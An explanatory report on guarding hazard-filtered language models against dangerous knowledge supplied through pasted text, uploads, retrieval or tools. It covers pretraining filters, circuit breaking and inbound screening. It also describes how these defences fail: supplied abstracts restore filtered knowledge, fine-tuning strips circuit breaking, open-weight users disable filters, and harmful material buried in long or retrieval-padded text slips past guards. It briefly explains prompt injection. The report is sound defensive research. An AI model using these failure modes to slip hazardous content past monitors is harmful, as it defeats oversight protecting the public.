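# Guarding hazard-filtered language models against dangerous knowledge supplied in context, by retrieval or through tools

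## Filtered models, guards and the routes by which knowledge enters a session

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns most of its facts during pretraining, when its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text covers dangerous subjects, such as the biology of pathogens, and a model that has learned this material can pass it on to anyone who asks. One remedy is to screen the data before pretraining to remove dangerous technical material. A hazard-filtered generator is a language model whose developer has done this, and which writes the answers users see.

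Filtering training data limits only what the model learns in training. A user can still supply the missing material by pasting a scientific paper into the conversation, uploading a file or letting the model search the web. Developers therefore also run guards, separate systems that read what enters or leaves the model and can block, redact, escalate or log it. How the work is divided between the filter and the guards depends first on where the model's knowledge is located.

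### Weights and context

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output. They stay fixed in ordinary use. The context window holds everything the model can take into account while it writes: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the part of the answer already written. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of methods for adding information to a model's input, defines context as the sequence of tokens visible during generation. Supplied knowledge is information that reaches the generator during a session through pasted text, an uploaded file, retrieval or a tool result. It does not alter the weights, so it lasts only as long as it stays in the window, unless other software saves it and puts it back.

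A reader cannot always tell whether the knowledge in an answer came from the context or from the model's weights. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a behavioural test that counts whatever the input entails as contextual knowledge and everything else in the answer as knowledge from the weights.

Models can use information in their context through a capability called in-context learning. A model shown a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often carry on correctly without further training. Learning new facts or rules from a long document is harder, and *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models had almost certainly not seen in training, such as the complete legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depended on it. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it,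 the best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The context clearly supplied knowledge the tasks required, but the models still failed most of the time, often because they ignored it. Newer models have since done better.

One cause of such failures is conflict between the context and the model's weights. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often disregard context that contradicts what they learned in training. A filtered model has learned less about the filtered subject, so it may be least likely to disregard context on the subject where a developer would want it to.

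Before anyone had a large filtered model to test, *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argued that removing hazardous knowledge from a model does not stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. The paper gives the example of a model from which a developer has perfectly erased the concept of a tiger. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs those to reason about house cats and zebras. A user who writes that a tiger is a big striped cat restores the concept. In the paper's notation, *M*(*x*) ≈ *M′*(prompt + *x*) for a suitable prompt, where *M* is the original model, *M′* is the model after removal and *x* is a question about the removed subject. The argument also covers a model that never saw the material, since that is the most complete removal possible. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it requires the model to keep enough neighbouring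 knowledge to use the definition. A developer who wants a useful model of biology or chemistry will usually want to keep that knowledge.

### How a pretraining filter works

Most leading laboratories do some filtering of this kind, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but they disclose little about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the fullest public account. The project worked with proxy knowledge, which consists of harmless facts close to a hazardous field that stand in for dangerous ones. Its target was the biology section of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test built to measure such knowledge.

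The filter has two stages. For the first, the team used a language model to extract technical terms unlikely to occur in ordinary text from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as proxy material. A second pass discarded terms unrelated to biological risk, and a further check kept only those that occurred often enough in proxy papers relative to general biology papers, leaving a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Ordinary software then searched the training set's roughly 410 million documents for these terms and let through any document with fewer than two. This step takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

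The rest could go to the second stage, a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to judge what a passage is about, not just which words it contains. The classifier gives each document a probability of being proxy material, and the team removed anything above a very low cut-off of 0.0105. At a cut-off of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. Even the most compute-intensive version of the procedure added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

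O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discards every document with two or more blocked terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, roughly 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final phase of training on selected text. The weak filter treats the main phase in the same way, but in the final phase it uses the classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise be discarded, which lowers removal there to 4.96%.

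The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. On a version of the test that excluded questions other models could guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 42.97% and the strongly filtered one 35.37%. In a harder format, where the model never sees the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.34% and the strongly filtered one 24.44%, which is no better than chance. The strongly filtered model's ignorance is therefore convincing in the harder format but only partial in the first. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, with the score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, falling from 44.92% to 43.21%. These models are small by current standards and lack the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, and multiple-choice questions are a limited measure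 of what someone could do with an answer.

Two numbers describe how a filter errs, and the same two describe a guard. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that get through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. O'Brien and colleagues tried their blocklist on 10,809 proxy documents and 19,521 others:

- It caught 98.21% of the proxy documents, so the miss rate was 1.79%, or about 193 documents.
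- Of everything it flagged, only 44.02% was proxy material. That works out at about 13,500 harmless documents flagged out of 19,521, a false-positive rate of about 69%.

The second figure is very poor partly because the test was hard. A third of the harmless documents came from web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, and many of the others were biology papers. Across the web at large, the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there cannot be much higher than 8.42%.

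Training can tolerate many false positives. Even with the classifier in place, the filter removed an encyclopaedia article on a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short, but losing that article does the model no real harm. When a guard makes the same mistake, it blocks a person with a legitimate question.

### Four routes into a session

Once the model is in use, knowledge can reach its context in four ways, and different people control each of them.

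| Route | Who chooses the material | What the operator of the service controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | The user | The message as it arrives, with question and document run together |
| Uploaded file | The user | The conversion of the file into text, and so a chance to inspect the whole document first |
| Retrieval index | Whoever fills the index: the operator, a business customer or the user | What goes into the index, and which passages come out for which users |
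| Live search or other tool | The generator, which writes the query, and the strangers who published the pages | Which tools exist, which sites they can reach, and what happens to the results |

Retrieval means fetching documents from an index or the web and placing them in the model's context before it answers. In the first two routes the user already has the document and chooses to supply it, whereas in the other two the user may only ask a question and never see the source. The last route can be broad. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the gpt-oss models, released that August, as able to search the web and open pages, run Python code, and call any function an outside developer defines. They can do this repeatedly while reasoning, so one question may bring in many documents, each fetched in light of the one before.

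The routes also overlap. A service may split a long upload into passages and index them, which turns the file into a retrieval index for a single user.

### From document to answer

Whatever the route, the material follows much the same path:

document → extracted text → context window → answer → user

A guard can be placed at any of the arrows. The earliest is where the service turns a file into text or adds a document to an index. Nobody is waiting for an answer when a company builds its index, so the check there can be slow and careful, but it has to be done before anyone has asked a question. In live search, a guard can also act before any document appears, after the generator has written a query but before the tool runs it.

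The next place for a guard is just before the text enters the context window, where it can check a passage alongside the question. It can also remove one passage and leave the rest, which is less drastic than refusing the request. Classifying supplied material at this point or earlier, before the generator reads it, is called inbound screening.

After that, the generator reads its input and writes an answer, which a guard can check next. The guard can judge the answer alone or, as an exchange classifier does, judge each part of it together with the conversation that led to it. Many services show the answer as the model produces it, so a guard that waits for the complete answer cannot withhold the earlier parts. Finally, a stateful monitor can carry evidence from one message or session to the next, which matters when no single message reveals the user's purpose.

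Shumailov and colleagues define content filtering to include checks on both queries and responses, whether inside or outside the model. They conclude that a developer who removes knowledge from a model must keep filtering for as long as the model is in service, because users can keep trying to put the knowledge back. They also expect filtering to have limits, since whether a query is harmful can depend on its context.

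### Documents that carry instructions

Supplying a model with dangerous knowledge is easy to confuse with prompt injection, a better-known problem with retrieved text. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file so that a model reading it will follow them instead of the user. For example, a page about train times might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages. The user is normally the victim. When dangerous knowledge is supplied, the document may be an honest source, such as a journal article, and contain no instructions. The danger comes from the facts in it, which the user may want to misuse.

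The defences differ accordingly. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to settle conflicting instructions by rank, with the operator's system message at the top and text from tools at the bottom. A model that follows this ranking will ignore an order it finds on a web page but still use the facts there, since the search tool is meant to fetch facts. A service that reads outside documents likewise needs both a detector for commands addressed to the model and a detector for hazardous subjects, because the first has nothing to flag in a dry technical paragraph and the second has nothing to flag in the order hidden among the train times.

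### Hosted models and released weights

All the guard positions above assume that someone can intervene between the user and the generator. With a hosted model, the provider can, because the model runs on its computers and every document and answer passes through software it controls. The provider can tighten a guard overnight or close an account.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it privately, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the release is irreversible. A developer can publish a guard alongside the model, but the person running the model decides whether to switch the guard on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that users of open-weight models can disable external safeguards such as content filters with trivial effort. *Open Technical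 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that no central party can monitor how people use such models. A company may also run the same weights behind its own interface with every guard in place, but those guards protect only that company's service.

OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, then trained the models to browse the web and released their weights. The company acknowledges that after release it can't add protections or revoke access, and that some deployers will need to rebuild the safeguards that surround its hosted models. To help them, OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that run on the deployer's own machines and classify text against a policy the deployer writes, but a person with bad intentions will not install it.

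Much of the interest in filtering comes from people who work on open models, because a gap in the weights is present in every copy. In the blog post accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible protection only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. Closing the gap requires fine-tuning on the missing material, and the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of proxy text. The team concedes that this is not much computation and suggests that good data may be scarcer, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made a missing subject harder to restore by actively suppressing it during pretraining on an already filtered corpus. Their one-billion-parameter model needed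 more than 20 times as much medical text as a merely filtered one before it modelled such text as well as an unfiltered model. Supplying a document in context requires no further training, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

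## What a filtered model can do with a supplied document

O'Brien and colleagues measured how much of a filter's effect remains when a document supplies the missing knowledge. They had a model answer the same questions first without a passage containing the answer (closed-book) and then with one (open-book).

### The open-book test

The team took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP collection of proxy material and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, turn them into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had to meet three conditions:

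- It had a single correct answer, which an expert would know without seeing the paper.
- A non-expert would find it hard without the abstract.
- A non-expert would find it trivial with the abstract.

As a harmless example, an abstract might report that a certain dye fades fastest in acidic water, and the question would be which kind of water fades it fastest. In closed-book mode the model has to answer from what it learned in training, while in open-book mode it only has to find the right sentence in the abstract.

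The filtered models did little better than random guessing in closed-book mode. When given the abstract, they improved greatly and nearly matched the unfiltered model. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may need knowledge in both the weights and the context, which would explain the small remaining gap. An unfiltered model can use the passage to resolve uncertainty about a subject it partly learned in training, whereas a filtered model must rely on the passage alone.

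On this test, supplying a single paragraph undid most of the filter's effect. But the test makes a document about as easy to use as possible. The blog post compares it to perfect retrieval, since the right abstract is always supplied, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it. The abstract is short and states the answer, and the model only has to choose from a list of options, without writing an explanation. The test shows that a filtered model can find answers in a document about a subject it was not trained on.

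Applying a paper's method is much harder. The user has to work out which parts matter, adapt them to different materials and notice what the paper leaves out. The CL-bench results described earlier give some idea of the difference. Even the best model failed most tasks that depended on an unfamiliar document, although it was far more capable than the small models in the open-book test.

It is hard to predict how filtered models would compare with unfiltered ones on tasks like those. A more capable model gets more out of a document, which helps the person supplying it. But harder tasks also require more background knowledge, which the filter removes, so the filtered model might fall further behind than it did on abstracts. The open-book test can't separate these effects because it has only one size of model and one level of difficulty.

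### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. This safeguard did stop models from using the abstracts.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and later layers use the patterns in those numbers to choose the next word. Circuit breaking changes the patterns for one topic and leaves the rest alone. It works as follows:

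1. The developer collects two sets of text, one on the hazardous topic and one on harmless topics.
2. The developer adds small sets of trainable numbers, called low-rank adapters, to several layers of the finished model. O'Brien and colleagues added them at six layers, spaced from the 5th to the 30th.
3. On harmless text, training rewards the model for keeping its activations as they were.
4. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations to be at right angles to what they were.

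If *h*(*x*) stands for the original activations at some layer for a text *x*, and *h′*(*x*) for the activations after circuit breaking, the two goals are:

- harmless text: *h′*(*x*) ≈ *h*(*x*)
- hazardous text: *h*(*x*) · *h′*(*x*) ≈ 0

The dot product in the second line is zero when two lists of numbers, treated as directions in space, are at right angles. The later layers learned to respond to the old direction, but the new activations have no component in that direction, so the model can no longer interpret text on the topic.

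The team also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters the model's activations during training to provoke unwanted answers and the model learns to withhold them anyway. The two versions performed about equally well overall, but the second resisted some prompt-based attacks better.

A filtered model with either version of circuit breaking added failed to answer the open-book questions correctly, even with the abstract in its context. Filtering keeps facts out of the model's memory, but the model can read them in a supplied passage instead. Circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes a topic, and the model has to process a passage to use it. An abstract about the topic produces much the same activations as the hazardous texts used in circuit-breaking training, so the disruption occurs whether the fact comes from the weights or the context.

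This protection also blocks legitimate users, because the disruption depends on the topic and not on who is asking. A vaccine researcher who pastes in a paper gets the same useless answer as a person who means harm. A model that has only been filtered could help the researcher. O'Brien and colleagues count this as an advantage for hosted models, since a provider could open a database of sensitive papers only to trusted users. Circuit breaking on the same subject would prevent the model from making use of that database.

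Circuit breaking is also fragile. It quickly stopped working when the team trained its models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text with no special connection to biology, while the filtered models' scores on biology proxy questions did not change. A circuit-broken model still has the knowledge in its weights, and the adapters only disrupt its use, so further training can restore the old processing without teaching the model anything about the topic. A filtered model has no such knowledge to recover. A company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

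| | Pretraining filter | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer applies it | Before pretraining | After training |
| What it changes | What the model has learned | How the model processes the topic |
| Answers from memory | Near chance in the harder question format, partly reduced in ordinary multiple choice | Slightly weaker protection in the harder format, slightly stronger in ordinary multiple choice |
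| Answers from a supplied abstract | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model's | Blocked, when added to a filtered model |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | No change | Protection soon lost |

The two safeguards have different strengths, and the team found that a model with both resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with either one. But none of the defences held when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied text. This is less serious for a hosted model, because the provider decides who may fine-tune it and can inspect what they use. Circuit breaking offers little assurance that an open-weight model will stay unable to use a supplied document.

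A developer could also try to fill the gap with false knowledge. Models often disregard context that conflicts with their weights, so one with firm but wrong beliefs about a subject might reject a correct passage. O'Brien and colleagues tried training on false documents for a related purpose, to make the missing knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. They had Claude rewrite the proxy papers in two ways, one with changes that a non-expert would not notice and one with drastic changes that repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. Adding these papers to the final phase of training gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on biology proxy questions. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better on multiple-choice tests, and that papers altered one at a time, with no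 common story, never produced a consistent false belief.

### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

The open-book test gives the model the missing fact directly. Shumailov and colleagues consider a subtler possibility, in which the user supplies only a description and the model works out the rest. They use the term "ununlearning" for when a model gains removed or never-learned knowledge through the context. The term comes from "unlearning", the usual name for removing knowledge from a trained model.

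Their argument divides knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which the model can build from them. The tiger example from the previous section has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

- cat = ear + eye + tail
- tiger = cat + big + striped
- zebra = big + striped + gallops

Removing the tiger leaves all six axioms, since the cat and the zebra still depend on them. A developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would lose the zebra, which is harmless. The more a dangerous subject shares with harmless ones, the more useful knowledge the developer would have to remove to prevent the model from rebuilding it.

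The example also shows a problem with how researchers define success. By the usual standard, a model that never saw a tiger in training has unlearned tigers perfectly, even though a user can supply the concept by describing a tiger. That standard describes the model's weights, but the developer cares about what the model can do in a session.

How widely the argument applies depends on how much the model can derive from a description. A tiger is an easy case because the definition contains nearly everything that matters, but much technical knowledge can't be derived this way. Someone who understands what glue is and why it sets still has to measure or look up the exact temperature at which a particular industrial glue sets best.

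The closed-book results suggest that much of the filtered biology is of this second kind, at least for small models. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues kept nearly all their general knowledge, and so had most of the axioms, but they could still do little better than guess. The team proposes that filtering leaves a real gap because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no precise knowledge and which filtering has not reliably prevented.

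A more capable model could narrow the gap. The test questions mostly ask for facts, and the models tested had not been trained to reason at length. A model that can reason for many pages might narrow down an answer that a small model could only guess at. Shumailov and colleagues also warn that it is hard to predict what a model can infer from a given collection of harmless facts. The argument is therefore strongest for concepts and general principles, and weakest for details that come only from experiment.

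A user who supplies experimental details usually does so in a document that a guard can inspect. But if the user relies on the model's own reasoning, they might type just one short description in ordinary words, which a guard that looks only for hazardous documents would miss.

### Partial filtering and browsing in gpt-oss

Everything so far assumes a strict filter. Commercial developers may choose a milder one, because they have more to lose if the model becomes worse at ordinary biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on what a milder filter achieves. It is an OpenAI study of the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models, conducted before the model's release.

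For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether the cut made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model trained without the same cut. The two models score about the same on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. With refusals removed from both models so that they would answer, gpt-oss also scored in line with o4-mini on the biology tests, which suggests that halving the biology data had little effect.

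Wallace and colleagues conclude that this filtering brought no easy gains in safety. They add that this may be partly reassuring, since someone who trained gpt-oss on more biology text might not quickly gain much either. But they also acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents could raise the model's capabilities further.

The finding is compatible with the large effect in *Deep Ignorance* because the two filters did very different things. If ten papers in a dataset report the same fact, discarding half the dataset at random is likely to leave about five of them, whereas a strict filter tries to remove all ten. The comparison with o4-mini is also looser than the one O'Brien and colleagues made, because their models differed only in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways. The gpt-oss result is good evidence that halving the data on a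 subject is not enough to remove a model's knowledge of it, but weak evidence about filtering in general.

Browsing makes the effect of a filter even harder to see, because a model that lacks a fact but can search for it may score as well as one that remembers it. According to Wallace and colleagues, earlier OpenAI work showed that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk. They attribute most of the improvement in the worst-case biology version of gpt-oss to browsing and the absence of refusals.

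Tools made a smaller difference on general tests. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports these scores for the larger model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| HLE (very difficult expert questions) | 14.9% | 19.0% |

The tools included more than browsing, so retrieval may not account for the whole increase. Still, the small gain on GPQA makes sense, since its questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching.

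Browsing helped even less in computer security, where Wallace and colleagues set the model practical hacking exercises in a closed test environment. The model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures had other causes, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early on a promising approach. A supplied document is most useful to a model that is missing a fact, and helps much less if the model can't carry out a long series of steps.

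### What a passage leaves out

Scientists write papers for people who already know the field, so a paper rarely explains the background. It describes the version of a procedure that worked, with little about failed attempts. It also can't pass on the physical skill that comes from practice, which researchers call tacit knowledge. A bread recipe may call for kneading the dough until it is elastic, but someone who has never made bread may not know what elastic dough feels like or what went wrong if the loaf comes out flat.

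OpenAI used several tests of it on gpt-oss and other models in 2025, and compared the results with those of human experts.

| Test | What it asks | Human score for comparison | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | How to fix an error placed in a published laboratory procedure (108 questions) | 42%, the median of 19 scientists with PhDs | All below |
| TroubleshootingBench | How to fix an error in a procedure that is not available online (52 procedures, three questions each) | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | All below |
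| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to people outside the field | 63%, the 80th percentile of experts; 80%, the experts' most common answers | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions about failed experiments (350 questions) | 40%, the human average | All above |

The models fell short of the experts when they had to write their own answers, but did well when they could choose from a list. The tests also differed in other ways, so the format may not explain all of this difference. The open-book test of O'Brien and colleagues was multiple-choice, so a high score on it doesn't necessarily mean that a model could tell someone why an experiment had failed.

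TroubleshootingBench is the benchmark most relevant to supplied knowledge. Scientists wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories and changed at least several steps in any that came from a publication, so no search could retrieve a procedure with its answer. A model can still find related papers, but it has to work out what went wrong. ProtocolQA's procedures were public, so OpenAI blocked websites that might contain the answers and checked the models' browsing for cheating.

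These written tests don't measure whether a person could carry out the corrected procedure. OpenAI also notes that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that requires judging by eye. The scores date from August 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so current models may compare better with the experts.

A filtered model is also at a disadvantage on tasks like these because someone has to give it the background to a paper, which an unfiltered model can supply from memory. A user could paste in a textbook chapter along with the paper, but a beginner may not know which chapter is needed, or even that something is missing. The user of a filtered model therefore still needs some extra effort and expertise, but may need much less of them if the model can search for itself.

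### Could the user simply read the document?

If a model can find a dangerous paper with a search tool, a person can use the same tool and read the paper without the model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about their own result and expect the model to add little in such cases. On this view, a filter's failure on the open-book test matters little, especially when the user pastes in the text and so already has it.

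A person who has a paper may still be unable to use it. A model can explain a technical passage in plain language, combine results from several papers, adapt a method to the person's equipment and answer questions when something goes wrong. A specialist needs little of this help, which matters most to someone who has found the right paper but can't follow it.

The objection would also count against filtering itself. Much of what a language model knows about a dangerous subject comes from public text, so if a model added nothing to documents people could already read, filtering those documents out of the training data would be hard to justify. A developer who thinks filtering is worthwhile already believes that a model gives people something they can't easily get from the documents. With a filtered model, the user, or a search tool acting for the user, has to find the right papers, whereas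 an unfiltered model has already absorbed thousands of them and can draw on them at once.

The disagreement is therefore about how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. OpenAI's rules for judging dangerous capabilities use the same comparison. Wallace and colleagues explain that a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond the help they would otherwise have. A test score alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show how well the same people would have done with a search engine.

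Hong and colleagues made that comparison in a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026. Of the participants who could use language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The trial gives no sign that the models helped people complete the work, and to that extent it supports the objection. Nearly everyone in both groups failed, as one would expect if the main obstacle was something neither a web page nor a model could supply, such as practical skill.

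The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because so few people in either group succeeded, and a model may help with individual steps even if hardly anyone finishes. The trial also did not compare filtered models with unfiltered ones. Filtered versions of the same models would presumably have helped no more than the originals, so the finding is mildly reassuring about what supplied documents could have added in 2025. But current models are considerably stronger than the mid-2025 models the participants used, so the finding is a poor guide to what a current model could do for someone who gives it the right papers.

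## Screening uploaded and retrieved documents before the model reads them

A filtered model can find answers in a passage about a subject it never learned, so a provider may prefer to keep hazardous documents out of the context window. In inbound screening, a guard checks each file or search result before the model receives it. The steps are to extract the text, divide it into passages, classify them and act on the result, and a mistake at one step carries over to the next.

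### From file to verdict

Most guards read plain text, but people upload PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and photographs, so software has to extract the text first. Scanned pages need optical character recognition, which turns a picture of words into text. A chart may need another model to describe it. A row of numbers from a table means little without its column headings, so the software should copy the headings along with each row.

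The guard also needs to receive everything the generator will receive. Some generators read images directly, and a guard that receives only the extracted text will pass a page whose important content is in a photograph. A page that the software can't read should go to a slower check and not count as harmless.

Next, the software cuts the text into passages, typically of a few hundred words. Passages usually overlap a little so that a cut doesn't split a procedure in two. Each passage should keep the document's title and section heading, because "heat gently for ten minutes" could come from a cookbook or a chemistry paper. A retrieval index already stores its documents as passages, which the guard can use.

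The guard scores each passage for how likely it is to be hazardous, and the operator sets the score above which a passage is flagged. The guard should also score the document as a whole. Scoring passages helps find one hazardous page in a long report, while scoring the whole document lets the guard use the title, abstract and general subject to interpret an ambiguous page. Neither check catches harm spread over several documents. Detecting that requires a stateful monitor, which keeps track of earlier documents.

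After a flag, the operator has five main options:

| Response | What happens | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | The generator receives the document without the flagged passage | An answer with a gap that the user may not notice |
| Redact | Software removes particular details, such as quantities, and keeps the text around them | A paper without the numbers a researcher needs |
| Escalate | A slower guard or a human reviewer decides | Delay, and some loss of privacy if a person reads the file |
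| Block | The service rejects the document or the whole request | The user can't do the task |
| Log | The service records the flag and carries on | Nothing at first, though the record may count against the user later |

Dropping a flagged passage works best with retrieval, because the user usually hasn't seen the passage and the index may hold another that answers the question. A user who uploads a file knows what is in it and will soon notice that the model has ignored part of it.

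The time available for screening also depends on the route. A company can screen each document once, when adding it to an index, and store the verdict. It has only seconds to screen an upload. Live search is the most demanding case because new pages arrive while the generator is working, although a service that restricts search to approved sources has less to screen.

### Why a training filter makes a poor guard

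A pretraining filter does much the same job of checking documents for dangerous technical material, so a developer who has built one might want to reuse it as a guard. However, missing a dangerous document or flagging a harmless one does more harm in a session than in training.

A hazardous paper that gets past a guard helps the user far more than one that gets past a training filter. In the open-book test, a single abstract restored most of the lost performance, while a few stray documents in a huge training corpus probably teach a model very little.

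O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist wrongly flagged many documents, but their models lost little general knowledge as a result. If the same list screened uploads from a university biology department, it could block a large share of the department's ordinary reading.

The guard also has less time than a filter on training data, and a user whose file is blocked can try another, whereas most people who wrote the web pages in a training corpus had never heard of the filter. Legitimate scientists send the same papers as people who mean harm, so even a perfect reading of the text can't separate the two groups.

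### When harmless documents change the verdict

Documents can also distort a guard's judgement of the accompanying question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), by She, Peterson and colleagues, measures this effect. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering with the help of fetched documents.

The team tested five guards. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and the other two were the gpt-oss models, which the team prompted to do the same. The test set contained 6,795 harmful queries from seven public collections. For each query, a keyword search retrieved the five best-matching documents from nearly 28 million sections of English Wikipedia. Each guard classified the query alone and then with the documents attached. The documents were harmless background, so they did not change the correct classification.

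She and colleagues call a change of verdict a flip, and the flip rate is the share of cases in which one occurs. They also tested the guards on 54,179 responses that eight language models wrote to the queries. Each guard judged every response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its documents.

| | Guard judges the question | Guard judges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
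| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 that the team checked by hand |

The documents raised the average miss rate on questions by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst on questions, changing its verdict in 24% of cases, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse. On answers, it changed its verdict least often of the three Llama Guards. An operator who wants to use one guard for both questions and answers therefore has to test it on both.

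Surprisingly, a single document caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few more. Random documents also caused flips, though for most guards somewhat fewer than relevant ones. When the team switched to a retriever that matches by meaning instead of keywords, the flip rates fell but remained substantial.

A further test on 1,569 harmless questions, many of which sound alarming, suggests why this happens. The guards flipped their verdicts on these questions about 14% of the time, but here only a third of the flips were from right to wrong. Wikipedia text seems to push guards towards "safe" whatever the question, which corrects false alarms on harmless questions and hides real harm in harmful ones. The team suggests that guards may associate informational prose with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. Scientific papers are also informational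 prose, so they might have the same effect, but the experiment used only Wikipedia.

Neither remedy the team tried solved the problem. With more reasoning, the larger gpt-oss model flipped only about 0.5 percentage points less often on questions and 1.5 points less often on answers. About 20% of the time, the smaller one ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. The team also instructed the guards to ignore retrieved documents. This reduced flips for all five guards on answers and for three of the five on questions. But on questions, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong for four of the five guards.

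A simple precaution is to check the user's question and the documents separately. The documents then can't skew the guard's judgment of the question, but the guard also can't assess whether a passage is dangerous given what the user wants to know.

The experiment tested whether harmless documents distract a guard. All the harm was in the questions and answers, so the flip rates can't be used to estimate how often a guard would miss a hazardous paper.

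### Finding one harmful passage in a long text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) come closer to measuring that by placing harmful material inside long texts. They took short samples, some harmful and some harmless, from 17 existing safety tests and surrounded each with Wikipedia prose, bringing each text to between 256 and 32,768 words. They then tested 15 guards on these texts, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.

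With the strict settings, the average miss rate rose from 24% at the shortest length to 75% at the longest, while performance on harmless samples changed little on average. Miss rates varied widely between guards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, missing 16% of harmful samples at the shortest length and 31% at the longest, while WildGuard went from missing 14% to almost all of them.

To test whether length itself was the problem, the team made a second set of texts filled entirely with repeats of the harmful sample. The average miss rate rose only from 15% to 33%, so most of the loss comes from dilution, meaning that the harmful part is a small share of what the guard reads. A language model gives each token in its input a weight, called attention. In the six guards that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the harmful sample received between a fifth and a third as much attention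 at the longest length as at the shortest. When the team hid everything except the harmful sample, detection in long texts rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

One remedy is to have the guard read a document in pieces and flag the whole document if it flags any piece. At the longest length, this raised the six guards' average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful samples a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, from 40% to between 76% and 78%. But false alarms have little effect on the score in this test because 58% of the samples were harmful. On a real service the share would be tiny, and nearly all of a guard's flags could be wrong even if it had a good F1 score on this test.

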